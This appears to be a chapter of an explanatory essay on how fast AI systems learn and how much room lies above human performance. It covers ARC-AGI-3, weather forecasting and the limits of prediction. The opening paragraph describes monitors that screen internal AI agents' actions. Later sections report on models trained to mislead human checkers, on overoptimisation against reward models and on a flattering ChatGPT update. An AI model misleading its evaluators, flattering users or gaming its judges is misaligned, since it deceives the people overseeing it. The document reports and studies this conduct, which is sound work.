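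Anthropic uses copies on a far larger scale in its own work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. That figure counts running agents, not useful results, so it doesn't mean they were equivalent to 30,000 engineers. But with so many agents running, people can inspect little of their work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week and passes about 50 of them to a person.

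## Learning from few examples

Speed and copying let AI systems work through existing data quickly, but some situations are too new to have produced much data. Suppose a hospital sees five cases a day of a new disease. A system that needs ten cases to learn to recognise it will be ready in two days, while one that needs 10,000 will take five and a half years. Running more copies would not help, because they would all depend on the same cases. The less data a system needs to build an accurate model, the faster it can adapt to a new situation, which is why Sotala made sample efficiency central to his first question.

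### Why some people learn faster than others

Sotala's evidence came from differences between people. Some child prodigies perform as well as adult professionals before adolescence, despite having had much less time to practise. Researchers have linked this to high general intelligence, exceptional working memory and close attention to detail. The samples are tiny, however. Joanne Ruthsatz and Jourdan Urbach tested eight prodigies in 2012 and found that all had outstanding working memories, but their IQs ranged from 108, only slightly above average, to 147.

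Sotala also cited a study of children learning musical instruments. Those who already played another instrument learned faster, perhaps because they could read music without effort and so had more working memory free for the new instrument. Some children made far fewer mistakes the second time they played a piece. Slower learners seemed either not to notice their mistakes or to forget them by the next attempt.

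Sotala inferred from this that a machine with a larger working memory could master more complicated skills at once. It could also study all its experience as closely as chess students study grandmasters' games, predicting each move and working out what they missed when they guess wrong. People find this too tiring to do for long. He thought it plausible that AI could learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data".

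Two children can learn very different amounts from the same lesson, so learning speed depends on the learner, but this evidence doesn't show that anyone knows how to build a faster one. Language models already have something like two of the advantages Sotala described: they can take in a very long text at once, and their training measures the error on every token. Yet they need far more language to learn from than a child does.

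### The language a child hears and a model reads

Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organise a contest called the BabyLM Challenge, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most about 84 million by the age of 12. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). At three quarters of a word per token, this is about 27 trillion words, or 320,000 times as many as the child has heard. Someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute would need more than 200,000 years to finish them.

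The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model learns much more than the child. Qwen3's training data covered 119 languages and dialects, as well as programming and advanced mathematics. The BabyLM Challenge allows a closer comparison by limiting contestants to 100 million words of training text. In 2023 the winning model outscored models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests, which dealt mainly with grammar and basic comprehension. Machines may therefore be able to learn grammar from roughly as much language as a child hears. But the winner went through its text many times, and no model trained on so little text can converse like a 12-year-old.

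Children also learn from what they see and do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a child's eyes send the brain about 100 trillion bytes in the first four years, roughly as much as the text used to train a large model. Much of this data is repetitive, though, and children who are born blind still learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot explain the whole difference.

Another reply is that evolution did part of the child's learning. A neural network starts with random weights, while a baby's brain has been shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection. But the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each hold about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that genes instead encode general rules for wiring the brain. If so, people inherit a good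 way of learning and a few expectations about the world, but not detailed knowledge.

If evolution counts as part of human learning, it seems fair to treat pretraining as the machine's equivalent of evolution and childhood together. The better comparison is then between how an adult and a fully trained model handle something new to both.

### Learning in context

A trained language model can learn a new task from examples in its context. Tom Brown and colleagues made this ability widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. For example, a model shown three products with their stock codes can often work out the code for a fourth.

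A language model's weights do not change when it learns from a few examples in its prompt. Pretraining has taught it to look for patterns in earlier text, because doing so helps it predict what comes next. A model that can work out the rule behind the first nine rows of a table will predict the tenth more accurately. It uses the same ability when the examples in a prompt follow a rule it has never seen.

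Google tested a much harder case with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. It gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and some 400 translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, but did less well in the other direction. The comparison was with only one learner, who was not a gifted linguist. In 2024 Seth Aycock and colleagues found that the models they tested got almost all the benefit of the book from its example sentences and little from its grammatical explanations, which a good student would also use.

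A model loses what it has learned in context when the conversation ends, unless its harness saves notes. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills that, like playing the violin, take practice.

### Why new training can erase old skills

Developers can make a model retain new material by training its weights on it, but this may damage what the model learned earlier. For example, a tiny network might calculate w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are inputs and the w's are weights. It has learned to output 2 for inputs of 1 and 1, and both of its weights are 1. It is then trained to output 3 for inputs of 1 and 0. Because the second input is zero, training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now gives the right output for the new inputs, but for the old ones it gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

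The network forgot the old answer because nothing in the new training preserved it. It had room for both answers, since weights of 3 and −1 would solve both problems, and it would have found those weights if training had alternated between the two. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this kind of forgetting, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Their network learned to add one to a number, then lost the skill while learning to add two.

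Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, but each update then takes more computation, and they may not have the original data. Researchers in continual learning look for more efficient methods. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on older ones. Ordinary training reduced its score on the older questions by 89 per cent. When they changed only the few memory weights that the model used much more for the new facts than for other text, it learned just as much and its score fell by only 11 per cent.

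Another approach is to have the model write its own training material. Adam Zweiger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to rewrite a passage as study notes and then updated its weights on those notes. It later answered 47 per cent of questions about such passages correctly without seeing the passages again, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passages alone. But after a series of updates, it began to forget the earlier passages.

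*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, describes a way to make lasting changes to a model using what it learns in context. One copy of the model is given a demonstration in its context, and a second copy is trained to respond like the first without seeing the demonstration. The second copy forgot less than a model trained directly on the demonstrations. The experiments used short sequences of lessons, whereas an employee keeps learning for years.

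### Atari games in two hours

In narrow tasks, machines can learn from about as little experience as people do. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Weirui Ye and colleagues describe EfficientZero, which learned each of 26 old video games from 100,000 moves, or a little under two hours of play. Its median score was 109 per cent, on a scale where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is the score of a professional games tester after about two hours of practice.

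EfficientZero started each game with random weights, so it had to learn even that objects move and that falling into a pit is bad. It could learn from so little play because it learned to predict the effects of its moves and then used those predictions to search through possible moves, much as AlphaGo Zero searched using the real rules of Go. However, it did much worse than the tester at some games, and the tester was not the best player in the world at any of them.

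### ARC-AGI-3 and how it is scored

The best-known test of sample efficiency comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of puzzles to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was scoring 97.5 per cent on these puzzles and 90.4 per cent on a harder set, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

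Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that one of Google's Gemini 3 models, given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta without being told which colours the numbers stood for. It had evidently seen such puzzles in training. A company can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, leaving it little to learn during the test.

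For its third test, the foundation therefore built 135 small games and kept 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned into harder problems. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

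The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, then

level score = (h/a)²

up to a maximum slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, and an AI matches the baseline on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the third, and never finishes the fourth. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25 per cent.

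*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count toward the score, so an AI can think for any length of time between them. The score is therefore a fairly pure measure of how much experience a system needs, but a poor measure of its time or cost.

Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. This is better than a typical participant would do, because it excludes those who got stuck, but well below the best human player. When the test came out in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best result among the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Switching to the median raised Claude Opus 4.6's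 score from 0.25 to 0.50 per cent.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 20 times as high as the model OpenAI had released three months earlier.

| Model | Memory between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
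| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's own system | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model with different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older parts of a long conversation. A person working under the Standard harness would forget their thoughts after every move and have to rely on a notebook.

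The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the 37-point gap reflects what it could remember. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none". The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because all are tested under the same conditions. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people.

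A harness could also give a model hints about the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. By that rule, the higher score is legitimate.

Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. Companies trained the newest models after the format became public, and could have prepared for it without seeing the private games. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on his own private set of puzzle games and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than ARC-AGI-3 had shown. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 in one game that combined rules in an unusual way. This is evidence about Opus 5 rather than Astra, but the same doubt applies to both.

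Astra's records show that it wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand and used them to plan several moves ahead, which may be how it learned with so few actions. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the patrols and a third to check its predictions against what happened. A system with such programs can try thousands of plans without making a move in the game. This is close to the explicit simulation, corrected by feedback, that Sotala had hoped for.

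### Comparison with the best human learners

At its maximum reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that it can learn these games from less experience than most people need. ARC Prize based the human baseline on the median player who finished each level, so the result is not yet evidence that Astra is more sample-efficient than the best humans. ARC Prize also recorded the best first attempts by humans, but did not compare Astra with them in its report on the model.

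People were also asked to stop after about 20 minutes and had no notebook, while Astra could reason at length and write notes. Astra was also much more expensive. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished.

Outside narrow tasks, no system has yet shown that it learns from less experience than the best people. ARC-AGI-3 is broader than Go or a single video game, but its games have fixed rules and clear endings, and most human attempts lasted less than ten minutes. Playing the games also did not change Astra's weights. A stronger test would give a model and several gifted beginners the same few months of experience in an unfamiliar job, then compare how well each did the job and how well each could still do it a year later.

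## How much room there is above human performance

Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence think that in an unpredictable world, extra intelligence brings little benefit past a certain point. As Sotala summarised their argument, looking further ahead means weighing an exponentially growing number of possibilities. If each step can go ten ways, three steps can go 1,000 ways and six can go a million, so a planner with a thousand times as much computing power could look only three steps further ahead.

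### The forecast horizon

Better measurements run into a similar problem. In a chaotic system, nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. A small error e₀ in the starting measurements grows to about e₀e^(λt) after t days, where λ is the growth rate. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest one its user can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the forecast horizon:

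T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/e₀)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.25 degrees and can tolerate 4 degrees can forecast eight days ahead, because the error can double four times. Instruments ten times as precise would add (ln 10)/λ, or about 6.6 days. A 30-day forecast would need room for 15 doublings, 11 more than the original four, and so instruments about 2,000 times as precise as the original ones.

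In a system like this, more precision always makes it possible to predict somewhat further ahead. The atmosphere may be harder to predict, because errors in something as small as a cloud grow much faster than errors in the position of a storm, and then spread to larger scales. Each improvement in precision would then gain less than the one before. If the first halving of the error gained two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, no number of halvings would gain more than four days. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

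### How far ahead machines can forecast the weather

Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Later estimates are slightly longer, at about 17 days for the middle latitudes and over 20 for the tropics. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2019 that reducing the errors in today's starting measurements tenfold would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days.

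Conventional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve equations for the movement of air, whereas AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather. A neural network takes the state of the whole atmosphere, predicts its state 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input. A forecast takes minutes on a single chip. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that researchers once estimated that forecasting from past weather alone would require 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate applied only to searching the records for a day almost identical to today, though people mistook it for a limit on every method of forecasting from past weather. A neural network instead learns relationships that hold on many different days.

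*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of Google's AI systems with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each system produced a set of possible temperatures for places on land throughout 2022. The first two columns of results show how much better each AI system did than the raw physics-based forecasts three days ahead, on scores that reward accurate probabilities. The last column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

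| Forecasts | Gain, all temperatures | Gain, record heat | Records hotter than every forecast in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The best AI system's lead is large by the standards of meteorology, but it lets the system forecast only slightly further ahead. If forecast errors double every two days, reducing them by 25 per cent allows forecasts about 20 hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Most AI models still depend on physics-based systems to work out the starting conditions from observations.

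Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported earlier in 2026 that physics-based models were better at forecasting record extremes. Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of forecast being compared. Many AI models give a single temperature and are trained to predict the average of what might happen. If 36 and 40 degrees are equally likely, such a model forecasts 38 and never predicts the record of 40. Wessel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole sets of forecasts, and *Beyond the record* (2026) also found that AI systems that produce such sets did better than physics-based models on most variables, even beyond local records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the ranking depends on how heavily the score penalises false alarms, and that the models it compared contained similar amounts of information.

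How far ahead the weather can be forecast also depends on the question. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon in six weeks, but a farmer may only need to know whether the month will be dry. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* that many AI models become unstable when they run for much longer than 15 days. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) therefore trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It roughly matched the European Centre's physics-based forecasts, and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

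### A challenge to the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to test whether the two-week limit is real. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly made small changes to the starting weather until the forecast came as close as possible to what had happened. This reduced errors ten days ahead by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the originals for 33.

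The method requires knowing the outcome, so nobody could use it to forecast next month's weather. It was meant to show that a good enough starting point exists. If the real butterfly effect limited forecasts of the atmosphere to two weeks, no starting point should give a useful forecast for a month.

But the changes may have corrected GraphCast's own faults instead of errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the altered starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the errors in its four-day forecasts fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they also left the starting weather alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each known outcome. Errors over ten days fell by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they achieved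 by changing the starting weather. A good match with a known outcome therefore doesn't show that the starting weather was right. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit on how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted.

Another reason for doubt is that AI weather models lack the real butterfly effect, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the hourly version, which learned from faster changes, did so for only 2.0 days. Errors in the hourly version also grew in a way more like those in physics-based models. Leaving out detail seems to help AI models forecast, but it makes them poor evidence about how quickly small errors spread in the real atmosphere. The two-week limit on forecasting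 particular weather is uncertain, but it has not yet been disproved.

### Predicting people's lives

Sociologists have run a similar test of how well life outcomes can be predicted. Researchers in the Fragile Families study followed several thousand American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents, and interviewed their families repeatedly. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes a contest based on this data, the Fragile Families Challenge. Entrants received almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and how much material hardship it faced. The organisers gave entrants the outcomes for half the families to train on, and scored their final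 predictions on families whose outcomes they had not seen.

The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The contest attracted 160 teams, many of which used complex machine learning. The best scores were only about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. With a score of 0.2, the typical error is √0.8, or 89 per cent, of the error from guessing the average. The winning entries did only slightly better than the organisers' simple regression, which used four variables, three about the mother and one about how the child or family was doing at age nine.

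The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that the teams had extracted most of the predictive information in the data. A cleverer analyst with the same data would probably have done little better, as Anderson and Lawrence would expect. But the entrants had only about 2,100 families to learn from, and a survey leaves out much of what happens to a child. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families in depth and concluded that some of the unpredictability would remain even with large datasets and complex algorithms. The contest didn't include forecasts by people who knew the families, such as teachers, so it cannot show how close human judgment comes to the limit of what can be predicted.

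### Why a limit on prediction may matter less than it seems

Sotala accepted that prediction has limits, but argued that people may be far from them. Weather forecasting supports him. Useful forecasts have become about a day longer each decade, so forecasters in 1980 were several days short of what was already possible in principle. Forecasts improved because better satellites, theories and computers let forecasters use regularities in the atmosphere that their predecessors could not see. The validity of a field (how stably the cues relate to what happens next) therefore depends partly on what people can measure. Better instruments don't always help, though, and share prices would stay hard to predict if every trader had the same improved data.

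A small improvement in prediction can also be worth a great deal when someone can use it many times. Suppose a gambler has a 51 per cent chance of winning each even-money bet of £1. The result of one bet is almost pure chance, but after 10,000 independent bets the average profit is £200 with a standard deviation of about £100, so the gambler has roughly a 98 per cent chance of being ahead. Repetition doesn't help with decisions that come up only once, such as whether to start a war.

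A single event can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for a rare event that has huge effects and that almost nobody expected. As an extreme example of how chance can shape history, Kahneman and Klein asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. According to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead.

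Tetlock and Gardner also pointed out that a black swan matters largely because of its consequences, which are often easier to predict than the event itself. They had no evidence that superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001. But after the attacks, a good forecaster could have estimated the chance that the United States would threaten military action if the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden. A machine that worked out such consequences within minutes might gain more from an unexpected event than one that had vaguely predicted it. But the aftermath can bring further surprises, so this advantage also fades with time.

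People can sometimes act well without a long forecast. A driver can't predict where a car would be in ten minutes if nobody touched the wheel, but can keep it in its lane by correcting small errors as they appear. If errors double every two days but someone removes them every day, they never grow by more than about 41 per cent between corrections. Chaos can also reduce the effort needed to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity, along with several passes close to the Moon, to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. Where people can't steer, they can still hedge. A farmer who can't predict the rain can plant one crop that survives drought and another that does well in wet years.

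These replies seriously weaken the claim that unpredictability makes intelligence useless, but each is limited. Steering requires quick feedback and the power to act, and in politics or business other people are steering too. Hedging depends more on money than on intelligence, and people already do it. A machine's advantage would be greatest where fast reactions matter and it has enough control over the situation to use them.

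### How high the ceiling is in different games

There is no room above human performance in noughts and crosses. Two careful players always draw, so even a machine that has calculated every possible game cannot beat a careful child. Draughts has slightly more room. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides in the English version leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, perhaps its greatest champion, lost fewer than ten serious games in over 40 years, so the best human players were already close to perfect play.

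Chess had much more room. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating so far, 2882, in 2014. The best programs are now rated around 3,600 on lists based on games between computers. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a lead of 700 points would mean an expected score of about 98 per cent. Programs have also beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight.

The top chess programs may now be close to perfect play, because games between them usually end in draws. AlphaZero drew most of its 1,000 games against Stockfish, and its overall score of 57.5 per cent gives it an Elo lead of only 52 points. A player who won two games in a hundred and drew the rest would lead by 7 points. Organisers of computer tournaments now make programs start from lopsided positions, because almost every game from the normal starting position would be a draw. The most likely explanation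 is that perfect play leads to a draw and the best programs seldom make a losing mistake. The draws can't prove this, because programs built in similar ways might all overlook the same winning plan.

Go hardly ever ends in a draw, because the second player normally receives a bonus that includes half a point. AlphaGo Master won all its online games against professionals, and AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master easily, so there was plenty of room above the best people. Another measure of that room is the number of handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. Professionals used to guess that a perfect player could give them about three. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to the Chinese program Fine Art despite starting with two handicap stones. If the old guess was right, machines had already covered most of the distance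 between the best people and perfect play, but nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board.

Outside games, it is often unclear where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Mathematicians can always ask harder questions. Engineers face physical limits, but they can sometimes avoid a limit by changing the design. An ordinary silicon solar cell can turn at most about 29 per cent of sunlight into electricity, and the best laboratory cells already exceed 27 per cent, so a superhuman engineer could improve such a cell by only about two percentage points. But adding a layer of a second material on top raises the limit above 40 per cent. Chess players can't change the game this way, so people who judge from games may underestimate the room above human performance in fields where the task can be redefined.

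### Gifted children and chimpanzees

Two indirect arguments suggest that more intelligence would remain useful in such fields. The first uses the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He gave children of 12 or 13 the mathematics section of the SAT, a test for university applicants. It was hard enough to reveal differences among the top 1 per cent that ordinary school tests miss. Researchers then followed the children for decades.

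Among people whose early test scores were in the top 1 per cent, those in the top quarter went on to earn more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter, which suggests that greater intelligence still helps at that level. Harrison Kell and colleagues (2013) reported that among 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, more than 40 per cent had doctorates by age 38, compared with about 2 per cent of American adults. Better access to education cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because Gregory Park and colleagues (2008) found that early scores predicted patents and scientific publications even among people with similar degrees.

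The evidence covers a narrow range, however. On a normal curve, the top 1 per cent begins 2.3 standard deviations above average and the top one in 10,000 begins at 3.7. A trend between those points could level off anywhere beyond them. The high scorers may also have been more interested in mathematics or more encouraged. Patents go to whoever is first with an invention, so the brightest people may win more of them without greatly increasing the total number of inventions.

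The other argument compares people with chimpanzees. One reason to expect little from greater intelligence is that many search problems grow exponentially, so a machine might need ten times as much computing power for each small gain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) answered that evolution shows no sign of this pattern, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Sotala cited Yudkowsky's related point that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people can do vastly more. A fairly modest improvement on the human brain might therefore have equally dramatic effects.

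Yudkowsky called his own summary of human evolution "incredibly oversimplified". He argued that if a bigger brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, since brain size can respond quickly to selection. The brain's design must have improved too, and nobody knows how hard the next improvement would be to find. No scale measures how many times more intelligent a human is than a chimpanzee, so the gain is hard to compare with the fourfold increase in brain size. Much of what separates the two species comes from language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Today's AI systems already learn from that knowledge, so they cannot get the same gain from it a second time.

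## Work with slow, unclear or costly feedback

Language models learned most of what they know from text people had already written. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in 2016 that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. An orchard owner testing whether a new way of pruning produces more apples has to wait until autumn, and so would a machine. If Hibbard is right, even a system that thinks a thousand times faster than people would have to learn over an extended period.

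### Learning from records

Sotala replied that learners can also get feedback from records. He noted that chess students spend more time predicting grandmasters' moves in published games than playing live opponents. The original game may have taken an afternoon, but the student learns within seconds whether a guess matched the grandmaster's move. A computer can study a vast number of games at once.

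Sotala thought the same method would work for social skills. Forums, email lists and online videos contain huge numbers of conversations, so a system can predict the next reply in one and check the prediction against the actual reply without talking to anyone. The main delay would be finding, downloading and processing the data. Pretraining does much the same with every token of text, and the persuasion experiments show how well the resulting models can converse. Sotala also expected machines to master mathematics largely without outside contact, and the recent proofs support him. He thought that physics would probably need new experiments, but that a system might gain enough capability from the easiest fields alone.

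A learner can't tell from a record what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Suppose a customer in a recorded sales call complains about the price, the seller offers a discount, and the customer buys. A learner that would have asked about the customer's budget instead can't tell from the recording whether this would have worked better. In chess, it could try its own move and see what followed. With people, as Sotala acknowledged, it can only simulate their response using its current understanding of them, and it needs outside data to check that understanding.

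With enough recordings, a system could compare sellers who offered discounts with sellers who asked about budgets. The comparison would be misleading if sellers offered discounts mainly to reluctant customers, and it works only if people have tried both approaches. Records are therefore a good source of feedback on skills that many people practise in different ways, such as explaining or negotiating, but they provide little evidence about a treatment or business strategy that nobody has used.

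Records also leave out what people know but have never written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins described how laboratories had tried to copy a new type of laser. No team succeeded using written sources alone. The successful teams had been in touch with people who already had a working laser, and even these people did not always know which details mattered.

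People can write down some of this knowledge later. Researchers did this when they asked nurses how they recognised infections in newborn babies. Cameras and sensors could capture more of it, such as how a technician handles a sample. But someone has to do the interviews or filming first, so part of Hibbard's delay remains.

### Rewards from a judge

A strategy report or a lesson plan has no answer key, so developers can't use the verifiable rewards that work well in mathematics. They can instead have a judge score each attempt. One method uses a rubric, a list of criteria such as "identifies the main legal risk". A language model checks the attempt against each criterion, and the points it awards become the reward. Researchers use similar lists to test finished systems. *ShellBench* (2026) mentions a set of 200 professional tasks with 14,284 weighted criteria, about 71 per task.

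Another method is to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers in place of players. If A scores 1 point more than B, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers without further human input.

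Either kind of judge makes mistakes, and some of those mistakes favour poor answers. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent judging error, and each follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a system writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will score about 3.5 points above the mean on average, with half of the lead coming from quality and half from judging error. If the judge's errors are three times as large, quality accounts for only a tenth of the lead.

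Training amplifies a judge's errors, because it strengthens whatever features earned undeserved points. If a judge slightly favours long answers, the answers get longer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell, which meant that further optimisation was making the answers worse.

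Human judges have similar weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and by 18 points on programming problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

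*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this concern to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of this research involves questions whose answers are hard to check, so AI systems might produce work that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone.

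A flawed judge can still be useful. In Gao's experiment, quality improved at first, and larger reward models trained on more comparisons delayed the decline. A judge can also recognise work it could not have produced, as a film critic can recognise a great film. Training on a judge's rewards can therefore make a system better than the judge at producing the work, but only as far as the judge can still tell better work from worse.

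### Decisions with slow results

Ericsson did not think deliberate practice was possible in business management, teaching or consulting, because these jobs have no objective criteria for good performance. Even when everyone agrees on a criterion, such as profit, it can take a long time to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a good manager's investments succeed 55 per cent of the time and an average manager's 50 per cent. After n decisions, the success rate has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n due to chance. It takes 400 decisions for this to fall to 2.5 percentage points, half the gap between the two managers. At ten decisions a year, that takes 40 years.

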